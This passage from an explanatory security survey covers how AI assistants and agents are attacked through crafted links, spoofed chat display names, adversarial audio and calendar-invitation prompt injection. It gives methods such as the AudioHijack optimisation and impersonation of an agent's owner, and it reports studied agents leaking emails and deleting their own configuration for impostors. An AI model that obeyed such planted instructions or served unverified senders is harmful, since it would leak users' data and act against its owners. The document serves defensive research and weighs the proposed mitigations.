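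An assistant could store the source of each memory with its text, and ask the user before saving anything that came from a link or a web page. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), a study of apps that run inside ChatGPT, calls it an open question whether OpenAI checks where text came from before saving it to memory. Users can review their saved memories and delete any that look wrong, but few are likely to do this regularly.

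### How much each defence would help

**Filling in the prompt without submitting it** requires one keypress from the user and would have stopped the automatic attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot, but it works only if people can see what they are about to send. Luz (2026), in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, found that Claude's website filled in the prompt and waited for the user to send it, but didn't display text placed inside certain HTML tags. A user could see a request to summarise the news and unknowingly send a much longer instruction with it. In the demonstration, Claude copied an earlier conversation about the user's health into a file and uploaded it to the attacker's Anthropic account.

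This happened because the characters were not normalised. The front end could have prevented it by removing or showing the tags. It could also limit the length of prefilled prompts, since few people will read 40 lines before pressing Enter.

**Marking prompt text as link-supplied** would let ordinary code treat it as untrusted. The front end can apply this label reliably because it reads the prompt from the link's address. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (August 2026) described an attack on Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian. Rovo neither labelled the text this way nor showed a warning. One click was usually enough to make Rovo search a company's documents, and its research agent could then send the results to the public web. The attacker didn't need to know which company the victim worked for, because Atlassian filled in a missing organisation number automatically.

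**Withholding private data until the user confirms** is a natural use for the label. Luz suggests that an assistant ask for approval before using any tool in response to the first prompt. Most questions supplied by links, like the one about Peru, don't need private data, so the confirmation would rarely interrupt users.

However, a rule that covers only the first prompt is easy to get around. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* describes a link that opened Anthropic's desktop app and ran a prompt automatically. The prompt contained a request for a picture made of text characters, then an instruction to add a "remote debugging" feature to any program Claude wrote later. The app collapsed long messages, so the user saw only the part about the picture. When the user later asked for a program, they approved the request to save a file because they expected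 it, and the program then connected to the attacker's computer. To prevent this, the label would have to last for the whole conversation, and the approval request would have to show the file's contents.

**Keeping safeguards on for every request** would have defeated Reprompt's main trick. The simplest way to do this is to run the check inside the tool that fetches web pages, every time the model calls it. A check that looks for recognisable private data can still miss the same data in another form, such as the base64 that LayerX used. Restricting which addresses the assistant may contact doesn't depend on recognising the data, but it has the weakness that SearchLeak exposed through Bing.

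Companies can also search their email and chat logs for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source", as Microsoft recommends. This would find many of the marketers' links, but an attacker can choose other words. Filters that check a link's domain are little use because the links lead to the assistant's real website.

### What vendors have changed

| Product | What a link could do | Vendor's response |
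|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Run a prompt | Restricted automatic submission in July 2025 |
| Perplexity Comet | Run a prompt that searched memory | Rejected LayerX's report |
| Copilot Personal | Run a prompt | Patched in January and August 2026 |
| Claude website | Fill the box with partly hidden text | Fixed by March 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot search | Run a prompt | Fixed by June 2026 |
| Rovo | Run a prompt | Fixed by August 2026 |
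| Claude Desktop | Run a prompt | Fills the box and waits, from version 1.1.2321 |

Anthropic's rule is the clearest of these, because both its website and its desktop app now wait for the user to send the prompt. OpenAI's approach is more convenient but depends on the browser correctly reporting where a request began. In its public record for SearchLeak, Microsoft says only that it has fully mitigated the flaw, so customers can't tell whether it stopped the prompt from running, moved the cleaning step or blocked the route through Bing.

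Google seems to have avoided part of the problem in Chrome. According to a post on its developer forum, *Set prompt to aistudio via url query parameter*, when someone types a question for Gemini in the address bar, Chrome sends it in a separate request header. An ordinary link can't set that header, so a question from the address bar can run immediately without letting strangers' links do the same.

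## Personal agents reached through messaging apps, 2026

In early 2026, many people began running an AI agent on their own computer and talking to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Slack. OpenClaw, the open-source program that made this popular, can give an agent access to its owner's files, a shell and online accounts. A message from the right chat account is enough to use the agent, without a password, so the front end must first identify the sender. OpenClaw often identified senders unreliably because several of its checks relied on names that anyone can change. In experiments where the model had to decide whether a sender was the owner, copying the owner's name was enough to take over an agent.

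### A chat account as the login

OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot and changed its name twice in January 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that the project had more than 200,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, within weeks of the second name change.

Say Marek installs OpenClaw on his laptop and, from the train, sends it a Telegram message asking for an invoice. An adapter for Telegram receives the message, checks the sender against a list, and passes the message to the gateway, OpenClaw's central program, which adds it to a conversation and runs the model. Any tool the model calls runs on Marek's laptop, and the answer goes back through Telegram. By default, shell commands run without an approval prompt, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*. Anyone whose messages pass for Marek's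 could therefore run programs on his laptop.

Chat platforms give each account a permanent ID, which is a number on Telegram and Discord. Users choose their own display names, and two people can choose the same one. Telegram's @usernames aren't a safe substitute for the ID, because one person can give up a username and another can take it. The ID is the right thing to check, although it doesn't prove who is using the account.

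The ID also has to come from the platform. GitLab lists a flaw in an optional mode in which Telegram sends messages to a web address that OpenClaw provides. If the owner hadn't set a secret for these requests, an attacker who could reach the address could send a fake record with Marek's number. Slack signs its requests, which prevents this kind of forgery.

### Leaving the decision to the model

A front end can check the sender's ID in code, or it can put the sender's name in the model's context and let the model decide whom to obey. The model then treats the name as more text and weighs it against the message's tone, the sender's stated reason and any earlier conversation, all of which an attacker can influence. Adding the ID to the context gives the model a reliable identifier to check, but a persuasive message may still outweigh it.

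*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a two-week test in which 20 AI researchers used six OpenClaw agents and tried to make them misbehave. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine with a shell, an email account, access to Discord and a memory it could edit. Each had an owner, but other people could also write to it.

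The agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as the request didn't look harmful. Two of them listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who wasn't their owner. Another researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, and then the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with that researcher. A fourth agent refused to give out a social security number from an email, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email.

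To test how Ash checked identity, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash detected that the user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then used the same false name to open a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted them as Chris. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted its memory and configuration files, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access. The researcher's ID was the same in both channels, so a line of code that compared it with the owner's would have blocked both attempts. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's instructions, which would help but would still leave the comparison to the model.

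The agents also resisted several attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator tags and similar tricks. Another refused to alter stored emails, though it was technically able to. A researcher also emailed two agents claiming to be their real owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both refused to believe the claim and confirmed their decision by asking the Discord account. Shapira and colleagues call this check circular, since an impostor would have given the same answer. An ID check in code would also fail to detect a hijacked account, so the agents did about as well here as an ordinary login would.

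The results were also inconsistent. When a researcher asked both Claude agents to move a file, one refused and the other complied, although they ran on the same model. The agent that refused later warned the other, which agreed to stop. Shapira and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a stable representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or coercively.

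The study shows that a takeover was possible, but it did not measure how often attempts succeed. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The study also did not test OpenClaw's own access controls, because the researchers deliberately let non-owners reach the agents and put no limits on tools.

### The checks OpenClaw makes in code

OpenClaw's developers recommend deciding first who can talk to the agent, then what it can do, and assuming throughout that someone can manipulate the model. The software includes controls for most of this, but several are optional.

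| Control | What it limits | Default | Flaw that weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing codes | Direct messages from unknown accounts | On since January 2026 | Approval also counted in some groups |
| Sender lists | Who can start the agent in a group | On | Lists could match changeable names |
| Required mention | Accidental starts in a group | On | |
| Separate sessions | One person's chat reaching another | Off | Session tools could expose transcripts |
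| Context filter | Quoted and earlier messages from people not on the list | Off | Teams thread history got past it |
| Tool limits | What a group or sender can make the agent do | Off | Names could match another user's entry |

**Pairing.** A stranger who messages the agent gets an eight-character code, and OpenClaw doesn't process the message until the owner approves the request. The codes expire after an hour, and only three requests can be pending for each chat account (OpenClaw, *Pairing*). Before this became the default, a bot whose owner hadn't set up a sender list "could be open to anyone", according to the release notes in OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026).

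Pairing leaves the owner to verify who sent a request. Someone using Dana's name could send one, and Marek might approve it from the list in OpenClaw's settings without checking who sent it. He could avoid this by having Dana read him the code over the phone. The first approval matters most because, if Marek gives it on the command line before naming an owner for privileged commands, OpenClaw makes the approved sender that owner.

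Owners can also let anyone send the agent direct messages. On Slack, this setting once let any sender run privileged commands, because the command-handling code treated everyone who could message the bot as authorised.

In OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.26, a contact's approval for direct messages could also wrongly apply to groups, according to OSV's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-32006* (2026). The flaw's severity score is only 2.3 out of 10. GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026) covers the same mistake in an adapter for Apple's iMessage and notes that under OpenClaw's trust model it is an inconsistency, not a breach between users. That seems fair, since an approved contact can already message the agent privately, where the agent often has more tools than in a group.

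**Sender lists.** Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 security advisories for OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026. Of these, 119 concerned the chat adapters, and the recurring cause was that OpenClaw identified senders by details that could change, such as names. Each of the 15 adapters had its own checking code, so fixing one didn't fix the rest.

The details varied by platform. Telegram's list could match @usernames. OSV's *GHSA-rmxw-jxxx-4cpc* reports that on Matrix, a chat network of independent servers, a display name or the right username on the wrong server could be enough to match. Discord's adapter simplified names before comparing them, so two users could end up with the same one (GitLab's *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026)).

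Similar flaws lasted until May. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) gives the Slack flaw a severity of 8.6 and says version 2026.5.3 fixed it, while NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) says version 2026.5.7 fixed the Discord one. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* explains how an adapter could admit an attacker even if it checked IDs on every message. When OpenClaw started, the adapter looked up the names on the owner's list and converted them to IDs. An attacker who had taken a trusted person's display name before a restart could get their own ID onto the list, and later checks would then accept it.

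Telegram's list now accepts only numbers, according to OpenClaw's *Groups*. On Matrix, owners have to turn on `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching` to match room names.

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the model's context, partly because OpenClaw closes reports that show prompt injection without a bypass of some other control. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that prompt injection is a minor problem for these agents.

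**Required mentions.** In a group, the agent normally responds only when someone mentions it or replies to it. This prevents accidental requests and saves money, but it doesn't identify the sender. OpenClaw can keep messages that don't mention the agent and give them to the model later as context.

**Separate sessions.** By default, everyone who sends direct messages to an OpenClaw agent shares one session, or conversation history. OpenClaw's *Session Management* warns that this would let one person see another's private messages. OpenClaw at one point changed its command-line setup to give each sender a separate session, but its *Access control and allowlists* describes the shared session as the default again. A shared session suits an owner who talks to the agent from several apps, but OpenClaw's security audit recommends separate sessions when it detects more than one person.

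Separate sessions can help an impostor if the model decides whom to trust. Ash's suspicion of the person impersonating Chris did not carry over from the old channel to the new one. Separate sessions matter much less when code checks the sender's ID every time.

The separation is also incomplete. By default, an agent that runs outside a sandbox can use its tools to search and read all other sessions on the same gateway. OpenClaw also once saved messages from one session to another under the user role without a provenance label, so the model could mistake them for the user's own instructions.

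An owner can forbid tools for a whole group and make exceptions for particular senders. Vibe Security Radar's *GHSA-wpph-cjgr-7c39* (2026) describes a flaw in which a sender's display name could match an entry meant for someone else's ID. Each entry now starts with a prefix such as `id:` or `name:`, which prevents the confusion but still lets an owner identify senders by name.

### Three people ask for the same file

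Marek adds his agent to a Telegram group with Priya and a contractor, Tom. Priya is allowed to ask the agent questions but not to open Marek's files, and Tom is not allowed to use it at all. Tom has changed his display name to "Marek". All three ask the agent for `budget.xlsx`, and Priya adds that Marek said she can have it.

If the model decides who gets files, its instructions might say that only Marek may have them. If it receives two identical requests from "Marek", one of them sent by Tom, it will probably send the file to both men because it has no reason to treat them differently. It may or may not accept a plausible excuse from Priya. If the front end includes the account numbers, the model could detect Tom's impersonation, as Ash detected the false Chris in the first channel, but it would still have to judge Priya's excuse.

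If code decides, the settings could look like this. The sketch follows an example in OpenClaw's documentation, with shortened account numbers:

```
telegram: {
  groupAllowFrom: ["1001", "1002"],       // Marek, Priya
  groups: {
    "-1001234567890": {
      tools: { deny: ["exec", "read", "write"] },
      toolsBySender: { "id:1001": { alsoAllow: ["read"] } }
    }
  }
}
```

| Account | Name shown | Model decides from names | Code decides from numbers |
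|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | Marek | Sends the file | Lets the agent read the file |
| 1002 | Priya | May believe the excuse | Runs the agent without file tools |
| 1003 (Tom) | Marek | Sends the file | Doesn't start the agent |

The code has to block `exec`, which runs shell commands, as well as `read`, because a shell command can also print a file. Listing the few tools Priya may use would be safer, since a list of forbidden tools leaves out whatever the owner forgot. This sketch, for example, doesn't block the tools that search other sessions, and one of those sessions might contain the budget.

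The code decides each request correctly, but the budget could still leak. OpenClaw posts the agent's answer in the group, so Priya and Tom can read anything it quotes for Marek. The group also shares one session, so Priya could later ask what the budget was, and the model could answer from the conversation history without opening the file. Marek can avoid both problems by asking for the file in a direct message, as long as his private session is separate from other people's.

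Tom can also influence the agent without starting it. By default, the model may read earlier messages from people who aren't on the list, or a message Marek quotes in his reply. Tom could plant an instruction there and wait for Marek to make a request, which would run with Marek's permissions. The context filter is meant to keep Tom's text out, but OSV's *GHSA-8pf2-vj79-4wxg* (2026) describes how messages from a Teams thread got past it in versions before 2026.3.31. The filter also wouldn't remove Priya's messages, because she is on the list. Under the rule David C recommends, the agent would lose its file tools whenever it read text by someone who isn't allowed to use them. Marek could then rarely open a file in the group.

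### One agent with several users

OpenClaw supports only a single owner or a team whose members trust each other, and warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's powers. It recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust each other, preferably on separate computers or user accounts. This advice is sound, but it substantially limits an agent that people reach through group chats. An owner who sees settings for individual senders could easily assume that those settings isolate users from each other.

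Researchers have begun to study agents that serve people with different rights. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) treats each user as a separate principal (someone whose instructions count) with their own level of authority and private information. The agent may give some users' wishes more weight than others'. Regardless of those weights, it can't satisfy a request that conflicts with one from a person of higher authority, and it can reveal information only to people the policy authorises. The limit on revealing information covers the gap in Marek's group, because it applies to everyone who will read the answer as well as to the person who asked.

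*Harness-MU* (2026) moves such rules out of the model and into hooks, pieces of ordinary code that run when the agent acts. In tests of four models on Muses-Bench, a benchmark for agents with several users, the system protected private information against all the access-control attacks. It also followed instructions up to 48.9 percentage points more accurately than the standard setup, so at least on this benchmark, stricter control didn't make the agents less useful. The result doesn't cover OpenClaw's problem with names, because a hook can apply the right permissions only if the front end has identified the user correctly.

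## Voice agents built on language models, 2025 and 2026

A microphone mixes all the sounds that reach it, without linking any of them to an account number. Voice agents that answer phone calls, operate apps and control household devices therefore start with even less information about the speaker than OpenClaw got from Telegram. In 2025 and 2026, researchers took control of such agents with doctored recordings and with a second voice in the room. In another attack, the hostile instruction was ordinary text in a calendar, and only the user spoke.

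### What a transcript keeps and what it loses

Voice agents follow one of two basic designs. In a cascade, one program transcribes the speech, a language model answers the transcript, and another program reads the answer aloud. In the other design, an audio-language model takes in the sound directly. An encoder converts the sound into lists of numbers, or into tokens from a fixed audio vocabulary, and these enter the model alongside any text.

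In a cascade, the transcript is a convenient checkpoint because ordinary code can log it, screen it or match it to a known type of request before the model acts. But transcription discards the speaker's identity, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) points out, so a developer who needs to identify the speaker has to check the recording separately. Transcription also introduces errors. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, instructs cascades to treat nonsensical input as a probable transcription error and ask the caller to clarify.

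*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to describe when this loss matters. Let $A$ be the audio, $T$ its transcript and $Y$ the correct answer. The condition

$$I(A;Y \mid T) \approx 0$$

means that the audio adds almost no information about the answer for someone who already has the transcript. The hypothesis is that an audio-language model and a cascade built on the same language model will then give the same answers and make the same mistakes.

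"What is the capital of Peru?" meets this condition, but "Open the front door" doesn't if Marek is allowed to give that order and a visitor isn't. If the two are equally likely to say it, the transcript leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether to obey. The audio removes that uncertainty if the voice identifies the speaker perfectly.

An audio-language model receives this information but may not use it to decide whom to obey. The model is also harder to inspect. *You Are the Trigger* warns that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves differently for a particular voice, which no transcript would reveal. A developer can log a transcript of the recording, but that transcript is another program's interpretation of the sound. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) adds that separate transcription and moderation cause delay and miss cues in the audio.

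In either design, an agent that understands a command must still decide whether to act on it. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three further tests: where the sound came from, whether the speaker was addressing the agent, and whether the speaker has the authority to direct it. A clear command from a television in Marek's kitchen can fail all three tests.

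### A recording that dictates the answer

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) presents an attack called AudioHijack. For example, a supplier might send Marek a recording of a meeting, which he asks his assistant to summarise. The attacker can alter the recording but can't see or change what Marek types or says. The attacker needs the model's architecture and parameters, which many developers publish. The same attack could arrive through an online meeting, or through media that an agent such as OpenClaw fetches from a message.

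AudioHijack slightly changes the sound of a recording, without adding a hidden spoken command, to push the model towards writing text the attacker has chosen, such as a complete tool call. If the model writes a valid call to send an email, the software around it sends the email.

To find these changes, the attacker takes an ordinary 15-second recording and adjusts it thousands of times to reduce a score with three parts:

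$$L_{total} = L_{adv} + \alpha L_{pen} + \beta L_{att}$$

The first part, $L_{adv}$, measures how unlikely the model is to write the attacker's text. The attacker doesn't know what Marek will ask, so the program averages it over 100 user instructions.

The third part deals with attention, the weights that determine how much each piece of the context contributes to the next token. In failed attacks, the user's question drew attention away from the altered audio. The researchers therefore added

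$$L_{att} = \max(\kappa - W,\ 0)$$

where $W$ is the average attention on the altered audio while the model writes the attacker's text, and $\kappa$ is a minimum. On the model Voxtral-Mini, attacks tuned to a single instruction worked on new ones 18% to 65% of the time, depending on the aim. Attacks trained on many instructions worked more than 77% of the time.

Models with an audio vocabulary posed an extra problem because they replace each piece of sound with the nearest entry in a list. A tiny adjustment to the sound usually leaves that entry unchanged, so the attacker can't calculate which adjustments would help. The team therefore used the nearest entry when running the model but a weighted mixture of entries when calculating the adjustments.

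The remaining part, $L_{pen}$, keeps the changes to the recording sounding like room echo. Noise added directly to a recording is often audible as electronic interference. AudioHijack instead splits the recording into frames of about 0.2 seconds and blends each with delayed copies of itself, as echoes from walls do. The echo pattern starts from a recording of how sound behaves in a room, and $L_{pen}$ penalises departures from what that room would produce.

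The paper calls the changes imperceptible but reports no listening tests. It relies on computed measures, such as an average signal-to-noise ratio of at least 28.6 decibels, which means the difference had about 1/700 of the recording's power. But the researchers compared the altered file with a version of the recording that had natural echo, not with the original. The scores suggest that the altered file sounds like a recording from an echoing room, and someone who knew the original might notice the echo.

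The team tested 13 models, each with 100 instructions not used to build the attack. For the five aims that didn't involve tools, such as refusing the user's request or displaying a phishing link, average success ranged from 84% to 94%. SpeechGPT was the exception, at 15% to 42%, probably because it has only 1,000 audio tokens, which left the attacker too few ways to adjust the sound. Simpler attacks seem to produce less uniform results. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues found large differences among five models across four kinds of attack.

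Only three of the 13 models could use tools. Attacks on them had average success rates of 79% to 96%, depending on the task, and both ends of the paper's headline range come from these tests. The lowest average was for a two-step attack that listed the user's calendar and emailed it to the attacker. This attack succeeded only 59% of the time on Voxtral-Mini, because the model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

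Chen and colleagues also sent altered recordings to three commercial services, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI:

| Attacker's aim | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the audio is empty or inaudible | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Show a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
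| Change the assistant's persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are too low for a dependable attack, and they are somewhat inflated because the team sent only recordings that had already worked on its own copies of related models. For Voxtral Small, it used recordings built for Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder. The services ran simple test agents with tools the researchers had defined, so the results don't show that anyone could have stolen a customer's data.

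No defence in the paper worked well against an attacker who knew about it:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Put examples of attacks in the prompt | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points for most aims |
| Have the model review its own answer | Detected 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of normal answers |
| Hide part of the audio and compare the outputs | Error rates of 21% to 36% when misses and false alarms were equally common |
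| Distort the audio and compare the outputs | Barely better than guessing |
| Inspect the model's attention | Detected 93% of attacks, and 98% of alarms were correct |

The attention check is the most promising, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have. When the researchers reduced the attack's pull on the model's attention to evade the check, detection fell to 69%, while the attack's success fell by no more than 10 points. The 98% figure would also drop in practice, because hostile recordings would be much rarer than in the test.

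### Through the air, and against cascades

Chen and colleagues gave AudioHijack's recordings to the models as files and didn't play them through a loudspeaker or test them on a cascade. A cascade would probably resist them, because the changes to the audio are meant to alter an audio-language model's answer, and a transcriber might write down only the words a person would hear.

There is separate evidence that hostile sound can still manipulate a model after being played aloud in a room. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on Qwen2-Audio in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. In an earlier version of the paper, they played computed noise from a laptop's speaker, recorded it on an iPhone and gave the recording to the model. The attack again relied on detailed access to the model, and this test did not use a live assistant.

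An attacker can also target a cascade's transcriber. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), researchers played 100 altered sentences in a room and re-recorded them on smartphones. The transcriber got 78% of words wrong, compared with 7% for unaltered sentences. Errors at that rate would make an agent useless, but to make it do something specific, an attacker must get particular words into the transcript, where a filter could find them. Attacks of this kind that work through the air are also usually audible, according to *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026).

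A second speaker in the room is a more practical threat, because the attacker needs no access to the model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, played commands while a user was talking to an agent. If the user's speech is $x_b(t)$ and the attacker's is $x_{adv}(t)$, the microphone receives

$$y(t) = x_b(t) + x_{adv}(t)$$

In Slack's tutorial, a few lines of code discarded the labels on each message. Here the sounds from the two sources mix in the air before any software can label them.

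The researchers disguised the second voice in ten ways, including the ultrasound method from DolphinAttack, distortion that resembled background noise, and speech in another language. They opened each command with a phrase that made it sound like a system update. In simulated tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker 69% of the time on average. Liu and colleagues caution that the simulation recorded which tools the model called and didn't prove that every real product would carry out the action. Selected attacks also worked on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, in tests with volunteers.

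Their defence separates the overlapping voices and checks whether the commands come from the same speaker, without needing a sample of the user's voice. It detected up to 96% of attacks but raised more false alarms when several people were talking, as in a family kitchen.

### The calendar entry that opened a window

A voice agent that identifies the speaker and transcribes every word correctly can still be attacked through the text it reads. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants with text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, though some calendar settings block invitations from unknown senders.

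Gemini used a central model, called an orchestrator, to plan tasks and start specialised agents for services such as Calendar and Google Home. Google had kept each agent's context private and didn't let one agent start another. But the orchestrator received every agent's output, and the Calendar agent's output included the titles of events. The attack on a smart home worked like this:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions in its title.
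2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events, and the Calendar agent passes the title to the orchestrator.
3. The title tells the orchestrator to wait until the user says something like "thank you", and then to use Google Home.
4. The user thanks Gemini, which opens the windows.

The delay got around Google's restriction because the orchestrator itself started the Google Home agent, apparently in response to the user's latest message. Other invitations switched on a boiler or the lights. On Android phones, Gemini could also open apps, so the researchers made it join a Zoom call that streamed the user's video and open a web address containing the titles of the user's meetings. In one test, Google Assistant read abuse aloud to a user who had asked about their schedule.

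A spoken interface probably makes such an attack harder to notice, since someone who hears a short summary never sees the odd title. The attack may also work more than once. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, notes that the instructions can take effect whenever the user asks about their calendar, though this isn't guaranteed.

The paper lists 14 attack scenarios but describes separate experiments for only 11. For the other three, the researchers inferred that phishing would work based on a test that promoted a fundraising page, cited an earlier demonstration of false information in Gemini's memory, and described an email worm as an extension of the data theft. They rated ten of the 14 threats high, very high or critical. They gave no success rates and tested only their own accounts, so the study shows that Google's production systems were vulnerable but not how reliably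 the attacks worked.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days and then reported adding more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links, and classifiers to detect hostile instructions. It reran the original attacks and variations, and said the fixes reached all users before publication. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had sent it videos of them. The statement included no figures on how often the new defences fail.

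The researchers also suggested having the assistant plan its response twice, once with the calendar text and once without it, and check with the user whenever the two plans called for different actions. This suits the attack well because listing Marek's meetings shouldn't require Google Home. The check would be less useful for requests that legitimately depend on outside text, such as "turn on the heating before my first guest arrives". It would also add cost and delay, which matter more in speech than in writing. Nassi and colleagues estimated that combining such measures would reduce every threat to medium risk or lower, but they didn't test this.

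### Callers who talk their way in

Companies also use voice agents to answer customers' calls, so an attacker can speak to the agent directly. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulated a bank's call centre, an IT support desk and a logistics company, using seven models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Another AI model played the attacker. It adopted five personas, such as an impatient customer or a confused elderly person, and had up to ten turns in each call.

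In one set-up, the agent could read customers' records directly. In the other, it could only send queries to a program that stood between it and the database. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the seven models.

| Attack | Direct access to records | Queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the identity check | 9% to 18% | 0% |
| Obtain private data | 14% to 28% | 0% |
| Gain extra privileges | 6% to 28% | 3% to 15% |
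| Plant false instructions or records | 4% to 19% | 7% to 15% |
| Waste the agent's time | 37% to 72% | 45% to 71% |

The first two rows are strong evidence for taking identity checks away from the model. An agent that can read the stored security answer might reveal it or accept a near miss. If the agent can't read it, the caller has to supply the answer, and ordinary code can check whether it matches. Each model faced about 50 calls for each type of attack, so a zero for one model is consistent with a true rate of up to 6%, but zeros for all seven are much more convincing.

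Query-only access did less to prevent the other attacks because they depended on what the agent agreed to do. False instructions succeeded slightly more often with it against all five OpenAI and Google models, although the samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. The bank could set a limit in code on the size of a transfer or credit increase, and the agent couldn't waive that limit. Time-wasting was the most successful attack and usually the least serious, though it costs money and could keep other callers waiting. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a related attack in which hostile input keeps an agent talking so that it never acts.

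Li and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each attack succeeded, and the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. Human attackers got past the identity checks more often than the automated attacker did, so the rates for direct access may be too low.

### Checking whose voice it is

Speaker verification compares a voice with samples that the person gave earlier. A typical system turns both into lists of numbers, much as Copilot's search does with text, and accepts the speaker if their similarity reaches a threshold $\tau$:

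$$\text{sim}(v, e) \ge \tau$$

Here $v$ stands for the new recording and $e$ for the earlier samples. A lower threshold admits more impostors, and a higher one rejects the real customer more often, for instance when they have a cold.

An attacker can raise the score by cloning the customer's voice or by adding computed noise to another voice. Loudspeakers and rooms distort this noise. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a method that trains a neural network to predict how a recording will sound after playback, then designs noise that still works after the distortion.

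The evidence on cloned voices is less direct. The synthetic voices that woke Siri in the DolphinAttack team's test weren't deliberate copies of the voice it was trained on. Liu and colleagues cite later spoofing attacks as a reason not to treat speaker recognition as a robust security boundary. *Aegis* includes voice imitation among its threats, but its simulated bank asked for a phone number and a security answer, so its results don't measure how often a clone would pass a voice check. A company that relies on such a check should test it with cloned voices of consenting employees, over the phone lines its customers use.

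Verification also creates data that needs protection. *Voice Agents* notes that the audio tokens inside a speech model can reveal a speaker's identity even when the transcript looks harmless. Deleting recordings but keeping the tokens may therefore leave customers identifiable.

### What voice alone should authorise

The table gives a rough assessment of the main defences against the four attacks. No study has compared them side by side.

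| Defence | Altered recording | Second voice in the room | Hostile calendar entry | Impostor on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the transcript | Unlikely to help, since the words are normal | Helps if the command appears in it | Helps only if it covers retrieved text | Helps little |
| Verify the speaker | No help | Helps if it covers every command | No help | Helps, except against a good clone |
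| Test for a live speaker | No help | May detect a loudspeaker | No help | May detect a synthetic voice |
| Confirm on a second device | Stops actions the user rejects | Stops actions the user rejects | Stops actions the user rejects | Helps if the real customer has the device |
| Limit what voice can authorise | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Transcripts are more useful if code compares them with what the agent is about to do. If Marek asked for a summary, the agent has no reason to send an email, whatever the recording contains. This check also works with an audio-language model if a separate program transcribes Marek's request. It works less well for open-ended requests such as "deal with this".

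Liveness tests try to establish that a person is speaking at that moment. They make sense for a door lock, but on a phone call the agent only receives sound that microphones and networks have processed. Asking the caller to repeat random words would defeat an old recording but not software that can clone a voice in real time. Liveness tests are irrelevant to AudioHijack, because Marek knows he is submitting a recording.

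Confirmation on a second device prevents an attacker from answering "yes" through the voice device's own loudspeaker, as happened with the Echo. The agent could send the request to Marek's phone, where he would unlock the screen and approve it. Code should build the message from the tool call, with the real recipient or the name of the door, because a hijacked model might describe the action misleadingly. Using a second device is inconvenient for people who rely on voice because they are driving, can't see a screen or have their hands full. It also fails for customers who call because they have lost their phone, and an impostor is likely to claim the same thing.

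A company can reserve confirmations for actions that matter by deciding in advance what a voice alone can authorise. Setting a timer needs no identity check. Reading out private messages could require a verified voice, and opening a door or moving money could require the second device as well. Ease of reversal is a poor guide to how much checking an action needs. Nassi and colleagues point out that an open window is easy to close, but a burglar may already have come in.

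A voice agent should have tighter limits once it has read a stranger's text, just as Copilot should after reading outside email. After the assistant reads an invitation from outside Marek's household, it should ask before using any household device for the rest of the conversation, because the attack on Gemini was triggered by the user's next message.

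## Attempts to rebuild a perception layer, 2023 to 2026

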